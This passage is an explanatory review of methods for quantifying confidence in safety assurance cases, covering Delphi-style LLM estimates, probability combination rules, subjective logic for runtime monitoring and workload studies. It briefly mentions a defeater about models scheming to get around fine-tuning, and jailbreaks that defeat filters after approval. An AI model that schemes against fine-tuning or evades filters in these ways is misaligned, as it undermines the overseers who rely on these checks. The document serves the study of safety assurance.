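These figures are illustrations, and nobody estimated them for a real company. Separately, Barrett and colleagues tried out a way of producing real estimates. It adapts the Delphi method, in which a panel of experts makes estimates over several rounds and sees a summary of the panel's answers after each one. Here the experts were 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI language model:

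1. Each copy takes on a role, such as macroeconomist or policy analyst, and estimates the probability of an event.
2. If the standard deviation of the estimates is below 10 percentage points, the process stops.
3. Otherwise, the copies see a summary of the answers and estimate again, for at most five rounds.
4. The final figure is a weighted average, with more weight for copies whose answers varied less between rounds.

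They checked the procedure on 100 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website. Metaculus posted the questions after 1 December 2023, and the model's training data ended in October 2023, so the model could not have learned the answers. The panel was better calibrated than the website's human forecasters, meaning its probabilities were closer to how often events happened.

An assessor needs more than calibration. If 40 of the 100 events happened, a forecaster who answered "40%" every time would be perfectly calibrated but could not tell likely events from unlikely ones. Also, the questions covered general news, so success on them is weak evidence of how well a forecaster would judge doubts in a safety case.

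Barrett and colleagues then asked the panel how likely eight defeaters in the original template were to hold. The panel put the probability that developers have too little incentive to shut a system down at 67%, and the probability that cyber risks may outpace monitoring at 71%. Seven of the eight estimates lay between 62% and 73%. The other defeater, that models might scheme to get around fine-tuning, received 19%.

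Over ten runs, the estimates for each defeater had a standard deviation of only four to seven percentage points, so the procedure is repeatable. However, 50 copies of one model can all make the same mistake. Some of the defeaters are also vague. For example, it is hard to say what would make "cyber risks may outpace monitoring" false, so the meaning of its 71% probability is unclear.

### From three numbers to one

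The illustrative doubts about the three subclaims are 52%, 19% and 44%. They add up to 115%, so the guaranteed confidence in the seven-day claim is zero. Multiplying the confidences gives

0.48 × 0.81 × 0.56 = 21.8%.

Barrett and colleagues state that both methods assume independent claims, but only multiplication does.

Bloomfield and Rushby later argued that multiplication is exact here, even though the steps depend on one another. For steps that all have to succeed, the chain rule of probability gives

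P(all three) = P(detection) × P(revision | detection) × P(removal | detection and revision).

The five days for revision start at detection, and the last day starts when the top claim fails. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore interpret the three figures as the conditional probabilities used in the chain rule.

This is right if the 81% is the assessor's confidence in revision, assuming that detection works. The subclaim's wording doesn't make this clear, because "within five days of detection" specifies only when the five days begin. Barrett and colleagues point out that the same staff and budget may serve all three steps. If so, learning that detection works would be a reason to be more confident in the other two.

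Suppose there is an even chance that the safety team is well run:

| | Well-run team | Badly run team | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 76% | 20% | 48% |
| Revision | 96% | 66% | 81% |
| Removal | 82% | 30% | 56% |
| All three | 59.8% | 4.0% | 31.9% |

The average confidence in each step matches the original figure, but confidence in the whole plan is 32% instead of 22%. An assessor who doesn't know how the steps are related can say only that confidence in the plan lies between zero and 48%, the confidence in the weakest step.

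The 21.8% figure also excludes the sideclaim that there are no delays between steps. Barrett and colleagues assign that sideclaim 80% confidence, and including it lowers the result to 17.4%.

### Rules for different kinds of support

Multiplying confidence in the separate claims suits a plan in which every step has to succeed. Bloomfield and Rushby propose different rules for subclaims that support a parent claim in other ways. They treat doubt as a set of scenarios in which the parent claim is false, and ask how much of that set the subclaims together rule out.

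Subclaims are diverse if they rule out doubts by different means. Suppose engineers claim that a program contains no unreachable code, which is hazardous because a fault could cause it to run. Testing alone makes them 95% confident, and static analysis alone makes them 90% confident. If the two methods leave doubts independently, the remaining doubt is the product of the separate doubts:

0.05 × 0.10 = 0.5%.

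Confidence is therefore 99.5%. For n diverse subclaims with doubts d1, d2, …, dn, confidence is 1 − (d1 × d2 × … × dn).

Independence is itself a sideclaim, and Bloomfield and Rushby multiply by the confidence in it. If that is 90%, the result falls to 0.995 × 0.90, or about 89.5%. They conclude that diversity adds little when the sideclaim is weak. But 89.5% is lower than the 95% from testing alone, and a favourable static analysis is no reason to trust the program less. The multiplication treats a failure of independence as if it destroyed all the evidence. If the engineers still have their 95% from testing in that case, their overall confidence is at least

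0.90 × 99.5% + 0.10 × 95% = 99.05%.

Multiplying doubts can also count the assessor's prior twice. Suppose the engineers were 90% confident before they ran either check. Static analysis alone would have left them at 90%, so it added no evidence, and their confidence after both checks should be 95%. Multiplying the doubts still gives 99.5%. With a prior of 80%, and methods that err independently, Bayes' rule gives 97.7%. The two calculations give similar answers only when the prior is near even odds. Bloomfield and Rushby advise checking how well evidence discriminates before using it, which should exclude a worthless analysis but does not correct the overcount for a useful one.

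Partitioned subclaims each cover a separate share of the risk. Their rule is a weighted average:

confidence = w1 × c1 + w2 × c2 + … + wn × cn,

where each c is the confidence within one part and each w is that part's share of the risk. In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, 60% of the risk comes from one hazard alone, 30% from a second alone and 10% from everything else, including both together. With confidences of 90%, 95% and 80%, the average is 90.5%. They then multiply by 99% for the sideclaim that the parts are separate and complete, which gives 89.6%.

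If the weights are the chances of meeting each situation, 90.5% is the probability that the system copes with the next one. The probability that it copes with all three is lower. It is at most 80%, the figure for the weakest claim, and is only guaranteed to be at least 65%, which is 100% minus the sum of the doubts.

A contained subclaim covers only ground that another subclaim already covers, as when a second test campaign repeats part of the first. Confidence in the parent is then at least the highest of the separate confidences:

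confidence ≥ max(c1, c2, …, cn).

For subclaims held with 95% and 90% confidence, this rule gives 95%. Bloomfield and Rushby see no use for such arguments in themselves, but the rule is a safe fallback when nobody can show that diverse subclaims are independent.

Sequential subclaims build on one another and follow the chain rule, as in the withdrawal plan. Bloomfield and Rushby compare the rules on three subclaims with confidences of 90%, 85% and 80%:

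| Relation between the subclaims | Calculation | Confidence in the parent |
|---|---|---|
| All needed, relation unknown | 1 − (0.10 + 0.15 + 0.20) | at least 55% |
| All needed, independent | 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.80 | 61.2% |
| Sequential, with later steps at 89% and 95% once the earlier ones hold | 0.90 × 0.89 × 0.95 | 76.1% |
| Partitioned, with weights of 50%, 30% and 20% | 0.5 × 0.90 + 0.3 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.80 | 86.5% |
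| Contained | highest of the three | at least 90% |
| Diverse | 1 − 0.10 × 0.15 × 0.20 | 99.7% |

An assessor who picks the wrong rule for combining confidence can greatly overrate a plan. Treating the three withdrawal steps as diverse would give 95.7% confidence in this plan instead of 21.8%.

A diagram of the argument may not reveal the mistake. Bloomfield and Rushby note that the withdrawal plan looks much like an argument divided over separate hazards. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) observes that a widely used graphical notation has clear symbols but a largely informal meaning. An assurance case should therefore state, at each step, which rule applies and why.

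A developer can also use the rules to find where to improve a plan. Barrett and colleagues suggest that the developer could look for novel attacks in both criminal chat groups and threat reports shared by companies' security teams. If each source alone gave 48% confidence in detection and the two were truly diverse, together they would give 73%. Confidence in the three steps would then rise from 21.8% to 33%. The gain depends on each source finding attacks that the other misses.

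### Why seven components need 99.3% each

The seven-day claim depends on seven separate judgements: three about evidence, three about the sideclaims that make the evidence relevant, and one about delays between steps. Barrett and colleagues asked how confident an assessor must be in each judgement to have 95% confidence in the overall claim.

If the seven doubts are equal and add up to 5%, each can be at most 0.05 / 7, or 0.71%. That requires 99.29% confidence in each component. With multiplication, the requirement is

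0.95^(1/7) = 99.27%.

The two answers are close because small doubts seldom coincide, so adding them counts very little twice.

One of the seven judgements is whether executives would take a profitable system offline within a day. An assessor who began with a uniform prior would have to see about 140 successful withdrawals in a row before giving the next a 99.3% chance of success. No developer is likely to have such a record, and drills are a poor substitute if the doubt is about how executives would behave under commercial pressure.

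Each component also needs higher confidence when the stakes rise or the argument has more components. For 99.9% confidence in the same seven-day claim, each component would need about 99.986%. A complete safety case with 100 necessary components would need about 99.95% in each to reach 95% overall. Barrett and colleagues warn that even 95% may be too low for the most serious harms, and leave open whether any realistic method could support more.

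A withdrawal plan can still reduce the risk of a catastrophe, but it cannot carry a strong safety claim alone. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year of a novel attack that would be catastrophic unless the developer withdrew the system in time. The developer claims that withdrawal works nine times out of ten, an assessor is 95% confident in that claim, and withdrawal never works if the claim is false. The yearly chance of catastrophe is

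0.01 × (0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 1) = 0.145%.

The plan cuts the risk to about a seventh. But the risk would stay below one in a million a year only if such attacks arose less often than about once in 145,000 years, and the developer would need separate evidence for that.

The example also includes a failure rate in the claim, which is one option Barrett and colleagues suggest. It is easier to justify high confidence that withdrawal usually works than that it always does. Another option is to add diverse arguments for the same claim, provided they do not depend on the same staff or assumptions.

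### Logic first and numbers last

*Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2022) treats numerical confidence as a supplement to other checks. The Assurance 2.0 method aims for an "indefeasible" justification, meaning that no credible new information would change the decision to deploy the system.

The first check is logical soundness. At each step, the subclaims and sideclaim together should guarantee the parent claim, and the evidence at the bottom of the argument must be strong enough for an assessor to accept it as true. The withdrawal plan needs its sideclaim about delays to pass the logical part of this check, because without it all three subclaims could be true and the seven-day claim still false.

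Assurance 2.0 keeps specialist knowledge out of the main argument where possible. A theory of how novel attacks spread, for example, would be a separate document for specialists to review. The argument would refer to it and justify its use. This keeps the argument short enough to check, but a mistake in the separate theory can still make the conclusion false.

The next step is to search for defeaters, which Barrett and colleagues compare to a trial in which one side makes the strongest case for safety and the other looks for flaws. They recommend challenges first from within the team, then from elsewhere in the company and finally from outsiders. In one earlier case, outside reviewers of a missile defence system found a risk of inadvertent launch. Someone involved in the review said the reviewers found it partly because they had not set out to confirm that the system was safe.

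A claim with an unresolved defeater counts as unsupported, and so does every claim that depends on it. The two defeaters to the withdrawal plan would therefore stop the assessment before anyone calculated confidence in the seven-day claim. Barrett and colleagues continued the assessment so that they could study the arithmetic.

They also propose a score for deciding which defeater to investigate first:

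priority = (probability that the defeater holds + gain in confidence if it does not) / effort.

In Barrett and colleagues' example, refuting the doubt about detection would raise confidence in the plan from 17% to 25%, and refuting the doubt about shutdown would raise it to 20%. Each doubt's score is the gain in confidence plus an assumed probability, divided by effort. With probabilities of 75% and 65% and efforts of 0.6 and 0.8, the scores are 1.38 for detection and 0.85 for shutdown, so the doubt about detection ranks first. The gains, 0.08 and 0.03, hardly affect this ranking because they are much smaller than the probabilities. Barrett and colleagues suggest using weights to adjust the balance between the two, and advise testing how sensitive the ranking is to those weights.

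Some defeaters remain as residual doubts. Bloomfield and Rushby sort these by risk, which combines how likely a doubt is to matter with how bad the result could be:

- A significant doubt exceeds the acceptable risk by itself, so engineers must remove or reduce it.
- A minor doubt is acceptable alone, but many together might not be. Ten unresolved warnings from a static analysis tool may be tolerable when 100 are not.
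- A group of minor doubts is manageable if its combined risk stays below the limit.
- A negligible doubt does not matter even when there are many like it.

The only doubts allowed in the finished case are negligible ones and manageable groups of minor ones. This rule is hard to apply to the withdrawal plan. The developer monitors for novel attacks because nobody can assess them in advance. If some doubt remains about the monitoring, Assurance 2.0 requires an estimate of the resulting risk, which depends on how harmful those unknown attacks would be. Barrett and colleagues suggest arguing that society could withstand and recover from an attack, but that argument would need its own evidence.

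Bloomfield and Rushby leave the numbers until last and use them mainly to compare arguments, find weak parts and decide how much assurance work a less critical system needs. An evaluator then writes a "sentencing statement" that records the deployment decision and the reasons for it.

### Counterexamples to numerical confidence

In a review for NASA, *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Holloway (2016) examined 12 techniques. Researchers had usually supported a technique with an example in which it gave a plausible answer. Graydon and Holloway reproduced these examples where they could, then changed the inputs to see whether the answers stayed plausible.

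In one example, a system is safe if engineers have eliminated two hazards and their list of hazards is complete. The original technique started with 85% confidence in the list. Bloomfield and Rushby give the results for two other values and compare them with their own rule, which multiplies by the sideclaim:

| Confidence that the hazard list is complete | Confidence in safety, original technique | Confidence in safety, multiplying by the sideclaim |
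|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 89.996% | 89.9% |
| 85% | 89.460% | 76.5% |
| 0.01% | 86.404% | 0.009% |

With the original technique, an assessor who was almost certain that the list was incomplete would still be 86% confident that the system was safe. Bloomfield and Rushby reply that Assurance 2.0 would reject such an argument as unsound before anyone calculated a number. Their rule also gives sensible results if someone calculates one anyway.

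Bloomfield and Rushby are less convincing in their reply to a counterexample to averaging. Two subclaims with confidences of 95% and 50% have an average confidence of 72.5%. If an engineer splits the stronger one into ten smaller subclaims, each still at 95%, the average rises to 90.9%, although nobody has learned anything. Bloomfield and Rushby call the example contrived. They argue that a tenth of a test campaign would justify less confidence than the whole, so the smaller subclaims would not all stay at 95%.

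That may be true when engineers divide the evidence, but a narrower claim can also be easier to support. A better safeguard is to fix each part's share of the risk before splitting that part into subclaims. If the ten smaller subclaims together keep the original half share, the result stays at 72.5%. With equal weights, splitting a claim can still change the result, and Bloomfield and Rushby use equal weights in one of their examples.

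The soundness check defends well against absurd inputs such as 0.01% but helps less with ordinary ones. In the unreachable-code example, every input is at least 90%, yet adding favourable evidence lowers confidence from 95% to 89.5%, which is the kind of implausible result that Graydon and Holloway looked for.

Their main criticism also still stands. They asked for controlled experiments or historical studies showing that a technique gives trustworthy results, because worked examples cannot show this. Bloomfield and Rushby derive their rules from standard probability and explain when each applies, which makes the rules easier to check, but they do not test whether assessors who use the rules make better decisions about real systems.

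### What practitioners think

Diemert, Shortt and Weber interviewed 19 practitioners about how they gain confidence in assurance cases. According to Barrett and colleagues, 13 had negative views of numerical methods, five had no clear opinion and one was positive. At most two named Assurance 2.0 as a method they would use.

Some interviewees doubted that anyone could reliably turn a qualitative judgement about evidence into a single number, and others doubted the results of the calculations. The one supporter had used Bayesian networks and found that experts could give useful estimates for them. Nineteen interviews cannot show which methods work, but they suggest that a developer who presents only a calculated confidence value will persuade few experienced assessors.

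Barrett and colleagues recommend giving executives a visual summary of the quality of the evidence, the strength of the argument, the agreement among reviewers and the calculated confidence. In their mock-up for the AI safety case, the calculated confidence is low, and they expect an executive to ask why. For the withdrawal plan, the developer could point to detection, the weakest of the three steps, because even perfect revision and removal would leave confidence in the plan at no more than 48%.

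## Confidence during operation: separating disbelief from lack of evidence

A developer cannot tell from a figure of 48% for detection whether the monitoring failed many trials or few trials were run. The developer would need to improve the monitoring in the first case and run more trials in the second. Subjective logic, a way of calculating with uncertain beliefs that Audun Jøsang introduced in 1997, records disbelief and lack of evidence separately. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (Herd and Heinemann, 2026) uses it to revise confidence in a safety argument while the system is running.

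### Two ways to reach one half

An opinion about a claim has four parts. Belief b is the weight of evidence for the claim, disbelief d is the weight of evidence against it, and uncertainty u is the weight left unassigned for lack of evidence. These three add up to 1. The base rate a, often 0.5, is the probability the assessor would give the claim with no evidence.

Suppose r results favour the claim and s results count against it. Adding a constant W gives a total N = r + s + W, and each weight is a share of that total:

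b = r / N

d = s / N

u = W / N.

W sets how quickly uncertainty shrinks as results arrive, and its usual value is 2. The opinion becomes a probability when the assessor divides the uncertainty according to the base rate:

P = b + a × u.

Jøsang (2016), in *Reasoning Under Uncertainty with Subjective Logic*, gives an example with two favourable results, one unfavourable result and a base rate of 0.9. Belief is 0.4, disbelief 0.2 and uncertainty 0.4, so the probability is 0.76. With a base rate of 0.5, the probability would be 0.6. The base rate matters less as results accumulate.

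Very different evidence can produce the same probability:

| | No results | 50 for, 50 against |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | 0 | 0.49 |
| Disbelief | 0 | 0.49 |
| Uncertainty | 1 | 0.02 |
| Probability | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Probability after ten more favourable results | 0.92 | 0.54 |

With no results, the engineers should start testing, because a few tests could change their minds. With 50 passes and 50 failures, ten more tests would make little difference, so the engineers should repair the system or look for a pattern in the failures. If all the passes came in daylight and all the failures at night, for example, they could make separate claims about day and night. Jøsang, Cho and Chen (2018), in *Uncertainty Characteristics of Subjective Opinions*, call a lack of evidence vacuity and conflicting evidence dissonance. They add that conflicting observations can come from a faulty sensor, manipulation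 or a real change in the situation.

With a base rate of 0.5 and W set to 2, these formulas give the same probability as the uniform prior used earlier for the reactor's software channel. Subjective logic therefore still depends on a prior, and an assessor who distrusts the uniform prior might prefer conservative Bayesian inference. The advantage of subjective logic is that it shows readers how much evidence supports each number.

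### A detector for traffic cones

Herd and Heinemann's example is a driver-assistance function that recognises construction sites on highways. One component is a neural network that finds traffic cones in camera images. The claim in the safety argument is that the developers have sufficiently reduced the weaknesses of the network and its data. Herd and Heinemann work through one subclaim, about the network's performance.

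In tests before deployment, the network found 2,334 cones and missed 106, a hit rate of 95.66%. The formulas turn these counts into a belief of 0.956, a disbelief of 0.043 and an uncertainty of 0.001. Herd and Heinemann then add some uncertainty by hand, because the test images may not represent real roads well.

The conversion blurs the distinction between a failure rate inside a claim and confidence in that claim. The 0.956 is an estimate of how often the network finds a cone. Whether the claim is true depends on the hit rate it specifies. With a uniform prior, the same tests give about 93% confidence that the network finds at least 95% of cones, but less than 0.1% confidence that it finds at least 97%. An assurance case should state the required rate before it assigns a degree of belief to the claim.

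During operation, a monitor watches a safety performance indicator, a measurement with a threshold that is tied to a particular claim. Here the monitor works as follows:

1. For each camera frame, it counts the cones within a set distance and the number that the network missed.
2. If the network missed at least half of them, the frame is a violation. Otherwise it is a success.
3. After every ten frames, the monitor turns the successes and violations into an opinion about the indicator.
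4. It uses that opinion to update the opinion about the claim.

Ten successes give the indicator a belief of 0.83 and an uncertainty of 0.17. Nine successes and one violation give it a belief of 0.75, a disbelief of 0.08 and the same uncertainty.

### What one bad frame does

The update has two parts. The first, cumulative fusion, adds the new successes and violations to the old counts, so belief rises slowly while the network performs well. The second penalises violations immediately by moving some of the belief in the claim to disbelief, in proportion to the disbelief in the indicator. This second part comes from Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2025), who treat such evidence as a defeater in *Integrating Defeaters into Subjective Logic-Based Quantitative Assurance Arguments*.

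The penalty is severe. Suppose the share of belief that moves equals the disbelief in the indicator, which is one-twelfth after one violation in ten frames. Starting from the test results, without the uncertainty added by hand, belief changes as follows:

| Frames observed | Belief from counting alone | Belief with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.6% | 95.6% |
| 10, with one violation | 95.6% | 87.6% |
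| 1,000, with one violation in every hundred | 96.6% | 47% |

After the first violation, belief would take about 4,400 clean frames to recover. If violations continued at one frame in a hundred, belief would keep falling towards zero, because each violation removes the same share of belief while each clean frame adds less as the record grows. The result would then depend mostly on how long the car had been driving.

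Herd and Heinemann deliberately depart from Bayes' rule to get a fast response to danger. The resulting number is useful as an alarm, but it should not go into a risk calculation as the probability that the claim is true. They suggest that a fall in belief could trigger more human oversight, new training data or a ban on certain driving conditions. To stop the system from switching back and forth, they would let operators wait until the fall has lasted for a set time before acting.

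The method was tested in a driving simulator. In one scene, the network missed several cones, probably because some were hidden from view, and belief dropped and then slowly recovered. In a scene without violations, belief rose. A short night-time scene left more uncertainty because it supplied too few frames, a useful warning that a single probability would have hidden.

### What counts as a success

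A network that missed four out of ten cones in every frame would never violate the indicator. Confidence in its performance would rise, even though it found far fewer cones than in the original tests.

Frames with no cones also count as successes. Counting alone would raise belief from 95.6% to 99.1% after 10,000 frames of empty road, or less than 17 minutes at ten frames a second, even though the network had no cones to find. The monitor should leave such frames out, just as an engineer would not count hours when a reactor had no need to shut down as successful shutdowns.

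The indicator also doesn't count false detections. A network that detected cones everywhere would get a perfect score while making the car slow down for no reason. To protect valid behaviour, the argument needs a second claim and an indicator for needless braking.

The simulator provides the position of every cone, but developers of a real car would need another source, such as people who label a sample of images, or a check for cones that the network detected only at close range. Neither source is perfect, so the argument would need a claim about how many of the network's misses the monitor fails to detect.

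The method assumes that successive groups of ten frames are independent. Frames taken a fraction of a second apart may show the same cones in the same light, so 1,000 of them could contain little more information than one. Herd and Heinemann leave the correlation between groups for later work.

### Passing opinions through an argument

A companion paper, *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments*, shows how to derive an opinion about the top claim from opinions about the evidence. In its method, each inference needs its own support, so for every step from a premise to a conclusion the assessor states two further opinions, one about the conclusion if the premise is true and one if the premise is false.

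The paper's example has a top claim that needs two subclaims. Two independent sources should support the first, but one of them has no evidence yet. Either of two safety measures is enough for the second. The assessor gives every inference a belief of 0.95 and an uncertainty of 0.05 when its premise is true. The results for the top claim are:

| Evidence | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
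| None | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Mixed | 0.74 | 0.05 | 0.21 |
| Certain | 0.86 | 0 | 0.14 |

Even when the evidence is certain, 14% uncertainty remains, all of it from the inferences. More testing would not remove it. The developer would have to better justify why the tests support the claims.

The second opinion, which applies when the premise is false, is harder to choose. The paper assumes that the conclusion is then certainly false and calls this conservative. But the premise "a valid test shows that the network works" can be false because the network failed or because the test used the wrong software version. A failure is a reason to disbelieve the claim, whereas an invalid test should only return it to uncertainty. The paper makes a similar slip when it varies confidence in an assumption, labelling one case "full uncertainty" but entering total disbelief.

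*Propagating knowledge strength through assurance arguments using three-valued logic* (Hafver, McGeorge and colleagues, 2025) avoids this mistake by marking each claim true, false or uncertain instead of using numbers. If the justification for an inference is false or uncertain, the conclusion becomes uncertain, whatever the evidence. In the paper's example, a program finds cracks in photographs as well as experts do, but experts might find more cracks when they inspect the structure in person. The claim that the program matches a physical inspection therefore stays uncertain.

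They warn that numbers do not show how strong the knowledge behind them is. Their own method cannot show gradual progress, because a single uncertain part can make the whole case uncertain. They have not yet tested it on real cases.

Using subjective logic also requires knowing which evidence is independent. If a developer calculates two performance measures from the same images and fuses them as independent sources, uncertainty falls by about half even though no images were added. The companion paper recommends averaging such evidence but leaves a systematic treatment of shared sources to future work.

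### Belief intervals and doubts that people count

Subjective logic grew out of Dempster–Shafer theory, which lets an assessor assign some weight to "true or false, I don't know which". Belief is a lower limit on a claim's probability, and plausibility, which is 1 minus disbelief, is an upper limit. The interval between them runs from 0 to 1 with no evidence, and from 0.49 to 0.51 with 50 results for the claim and 50 against it.

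Dezert, Tchamova and colleagues (2014), in *Can we trust subjective logic for information fusion?*, point out that belief, disbelief and uncertainty contain no more information than this interval. They also criticise Jøsang's fusion rule and his link between opinions and probability distributions. Turning an interval into one probability requires a further choice, such as a base rate. In their example, an interval from 0.10 to 0.60 becomes 0.35 with a base rate of one half and 0.27 with a base rate of one third.

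The two methods can give very different results when they combine sources. Suppose two teams each run 100 tests and see 60 passes. Cumulative fusion adds the counts and gives a belief of 59%. Dempster's rule multiplies the weights, discards the part where the teams contradict each other and rescales the rest, which gives 69%. If more teams reported the same result, the belief under Dempster's rule would approach 100%. That is wrong for a system that passes 60% of its tests however many teams run them, though it could make sense for independent witnesses to a single fact.

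A simpler approach is to count doubts, or "defeaters". fortiss' *Quantitative Assessment of Assurance Cases* describes a tool in which a goal marked 15/29 has 29 defeaters, of which the engineers have ruled out 15. The tool also calculates belief, disbelief and uncertainty from the defeaters. An assessor should check how it treats the other 14, because doubts that nobody has investigated are only gaps in the evidence, while any that proved justified are evidence against the claim.

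The count is easy to improve without making the system safer. If the engineers added 20 trivial doubts and answered them all, the score would rise from 52% to 71%. If they instead found five serious doubts and had not yet answered them, it would fall to 44%, so a more thorough search can lower the score. *Defeater Cards* (2026) calls the trivial kind "confidence-inflating" defeaters and recommends recording how severe each defeater is and why it was included or dismissed. A reviewer can then see whether the 15 answered doubts were the ones that mattered.

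### How much work the methods take

Graydon and Holloway had complained that nobody showed whether numerical methods were practical for large arguments. Diemert and Weber (2026), in *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases*, estimate the work for three of them:

- A Bayesian network method asks for a probability for each item of evidence, and for settings that determine how each claim depends on those below it.
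- A Dempster–Shafer method asks for two ratings of each item: how acceptable it is, and how confident the assessor is in that judgement.
- Certus, which Diemert and Weber developed, uses nine levels of belief from "reject" to "certain". The assessor writes rules for combining them, or picks a ready-made rule such as taking the lowest.

They modelled an argument with about 350 parts, close to the average size of six published cases. In the usual case, one step in five needs individual settings, and the software supplies defaults for the rest.

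| Method | Decisions, usual case | Hours, usual case | Decisions, worst case | Hours, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certus | 390 | 13 | 10,141 | 270 |
| Bayesian network | 480 | 14 | 971 | 18 |
| Dempster–Shafer | 735 | 26 | 1,716 | 34 |

The worst case for Certus is so large because the assessor would write a separate rule for every combination of levels.

Diemert and Weber chose five minutes for each decision about evidence and 30 seconds for each decision about an inference. They call these values intuitive, and nobody timed any assessors. Other values would not change the usual-case ranking, because Dempster–Shafer needs the most decisions of both kinds, and Certus needs as many decisions about evidence as the Bayesian network but fewer about inferences. Other values would change the gaps between the methods. Decisions about evidence take 11 of the 13 hours for Certus and 22 of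 the 26 for Dempster–Shafer, which needs two ratings per item. If the second rating took one minute instead of five, the Dempster–Shafer total would fall to about 17 hours.

Two or three days of work is modest for a critical system, so the usual-case figures weaken the objection that these methods take too long. They do not show which method gives the most trustworthy answer. A system that changes every week would also need repeated assessments. Diemert's thesis, *Confidence in Dynamic Assurance Cases* (2026), extends Certus so that beliefs can depend on live indicators and on whether a piece of evidence is available. This saves some of the repeated work, but people still have to judge whether the rules remain right.

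### When old evidence stops applying

Field data can raise confidence if the monitor would have detected a failure, the system met conditions that could have caused one, and the same system will operate under similar conditions in future. These requirements are often easier to meet for valid behaviour than for attacks. The heating plant's filter handles legitimate messages all day, and staff will complain if it drops one. If 30,000 representative, independent routine messages pass without a false block, the engineers can be about 95% confident that the filter blocks fewer than one in 10,000 such messages. A year without a known breach is much weaker evidence that the filter stops attacks, since perhaps nobody attacked, or an attacker got through unnoticed.

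Jøsang and colleagues note that if evidence "never decays", uncertainty can only fall over time. To allow for ageing, Herd and Heinemann suggest increasing uncertainty when no fresh evidence arrives. However, time alone is a poor guide, because a new camera could make the cone tests irrelevant in a day. If the tests instead lost half their weight every year, uncertainty would still be only 0.7% after three years and would take ten years to reach 46%.

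A change to the system should therefore trigger an immediate review of the evidence. The engineers may be able to argue that the change does not affect a particular test. If they are 70% confident of this, they could keep 70% of the belief and disbelief and move the rest to uncertainty. For the cone detector, belief would fall from 0.956 to 0.669 and uncertainty would rise to about 0.30, while disbelief would fall slightly. The new camera has not failed any tests, so there is no reason for disbelief to rise.

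New users or surroundings can have the same effect even if the software doesn't change. Cones may be a different colour outside the country where a cone detector was tested, and a chatbot's filters will wrongly block more requests if it becomes popular with chemists. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (2023) argues that engineers cannot get reliable numbers when they do not know the structure of the situation they are measuring. They should then restrict the claim to familiar conditions until they have new evidence.

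Attackers can deliberately make evidence obsolete. A newly published jailbreak may defeat a filter that passed every earlier test, even though neither the filter nor its ordinary users have changed. Singh (2026) proves in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* that a finite assessment cannot rule out an adversary who acts only after approval. The operator therefore has to keep watching after release and be able to withdraw the approval. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* recommends a quick way to investigate threats discovered after deployment.

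Engineers should therefore record which events would invalidate each piece of evidence. For the heating plant, a new kind of attack message would require new tests for missed threats, but the record of false blocks could remain valid. If the office installed new control software, the engineers would have to check for false blocks again, even if the attackers had learned nothing new. Changing the list of permitted messages could affect both kinds of evidence.
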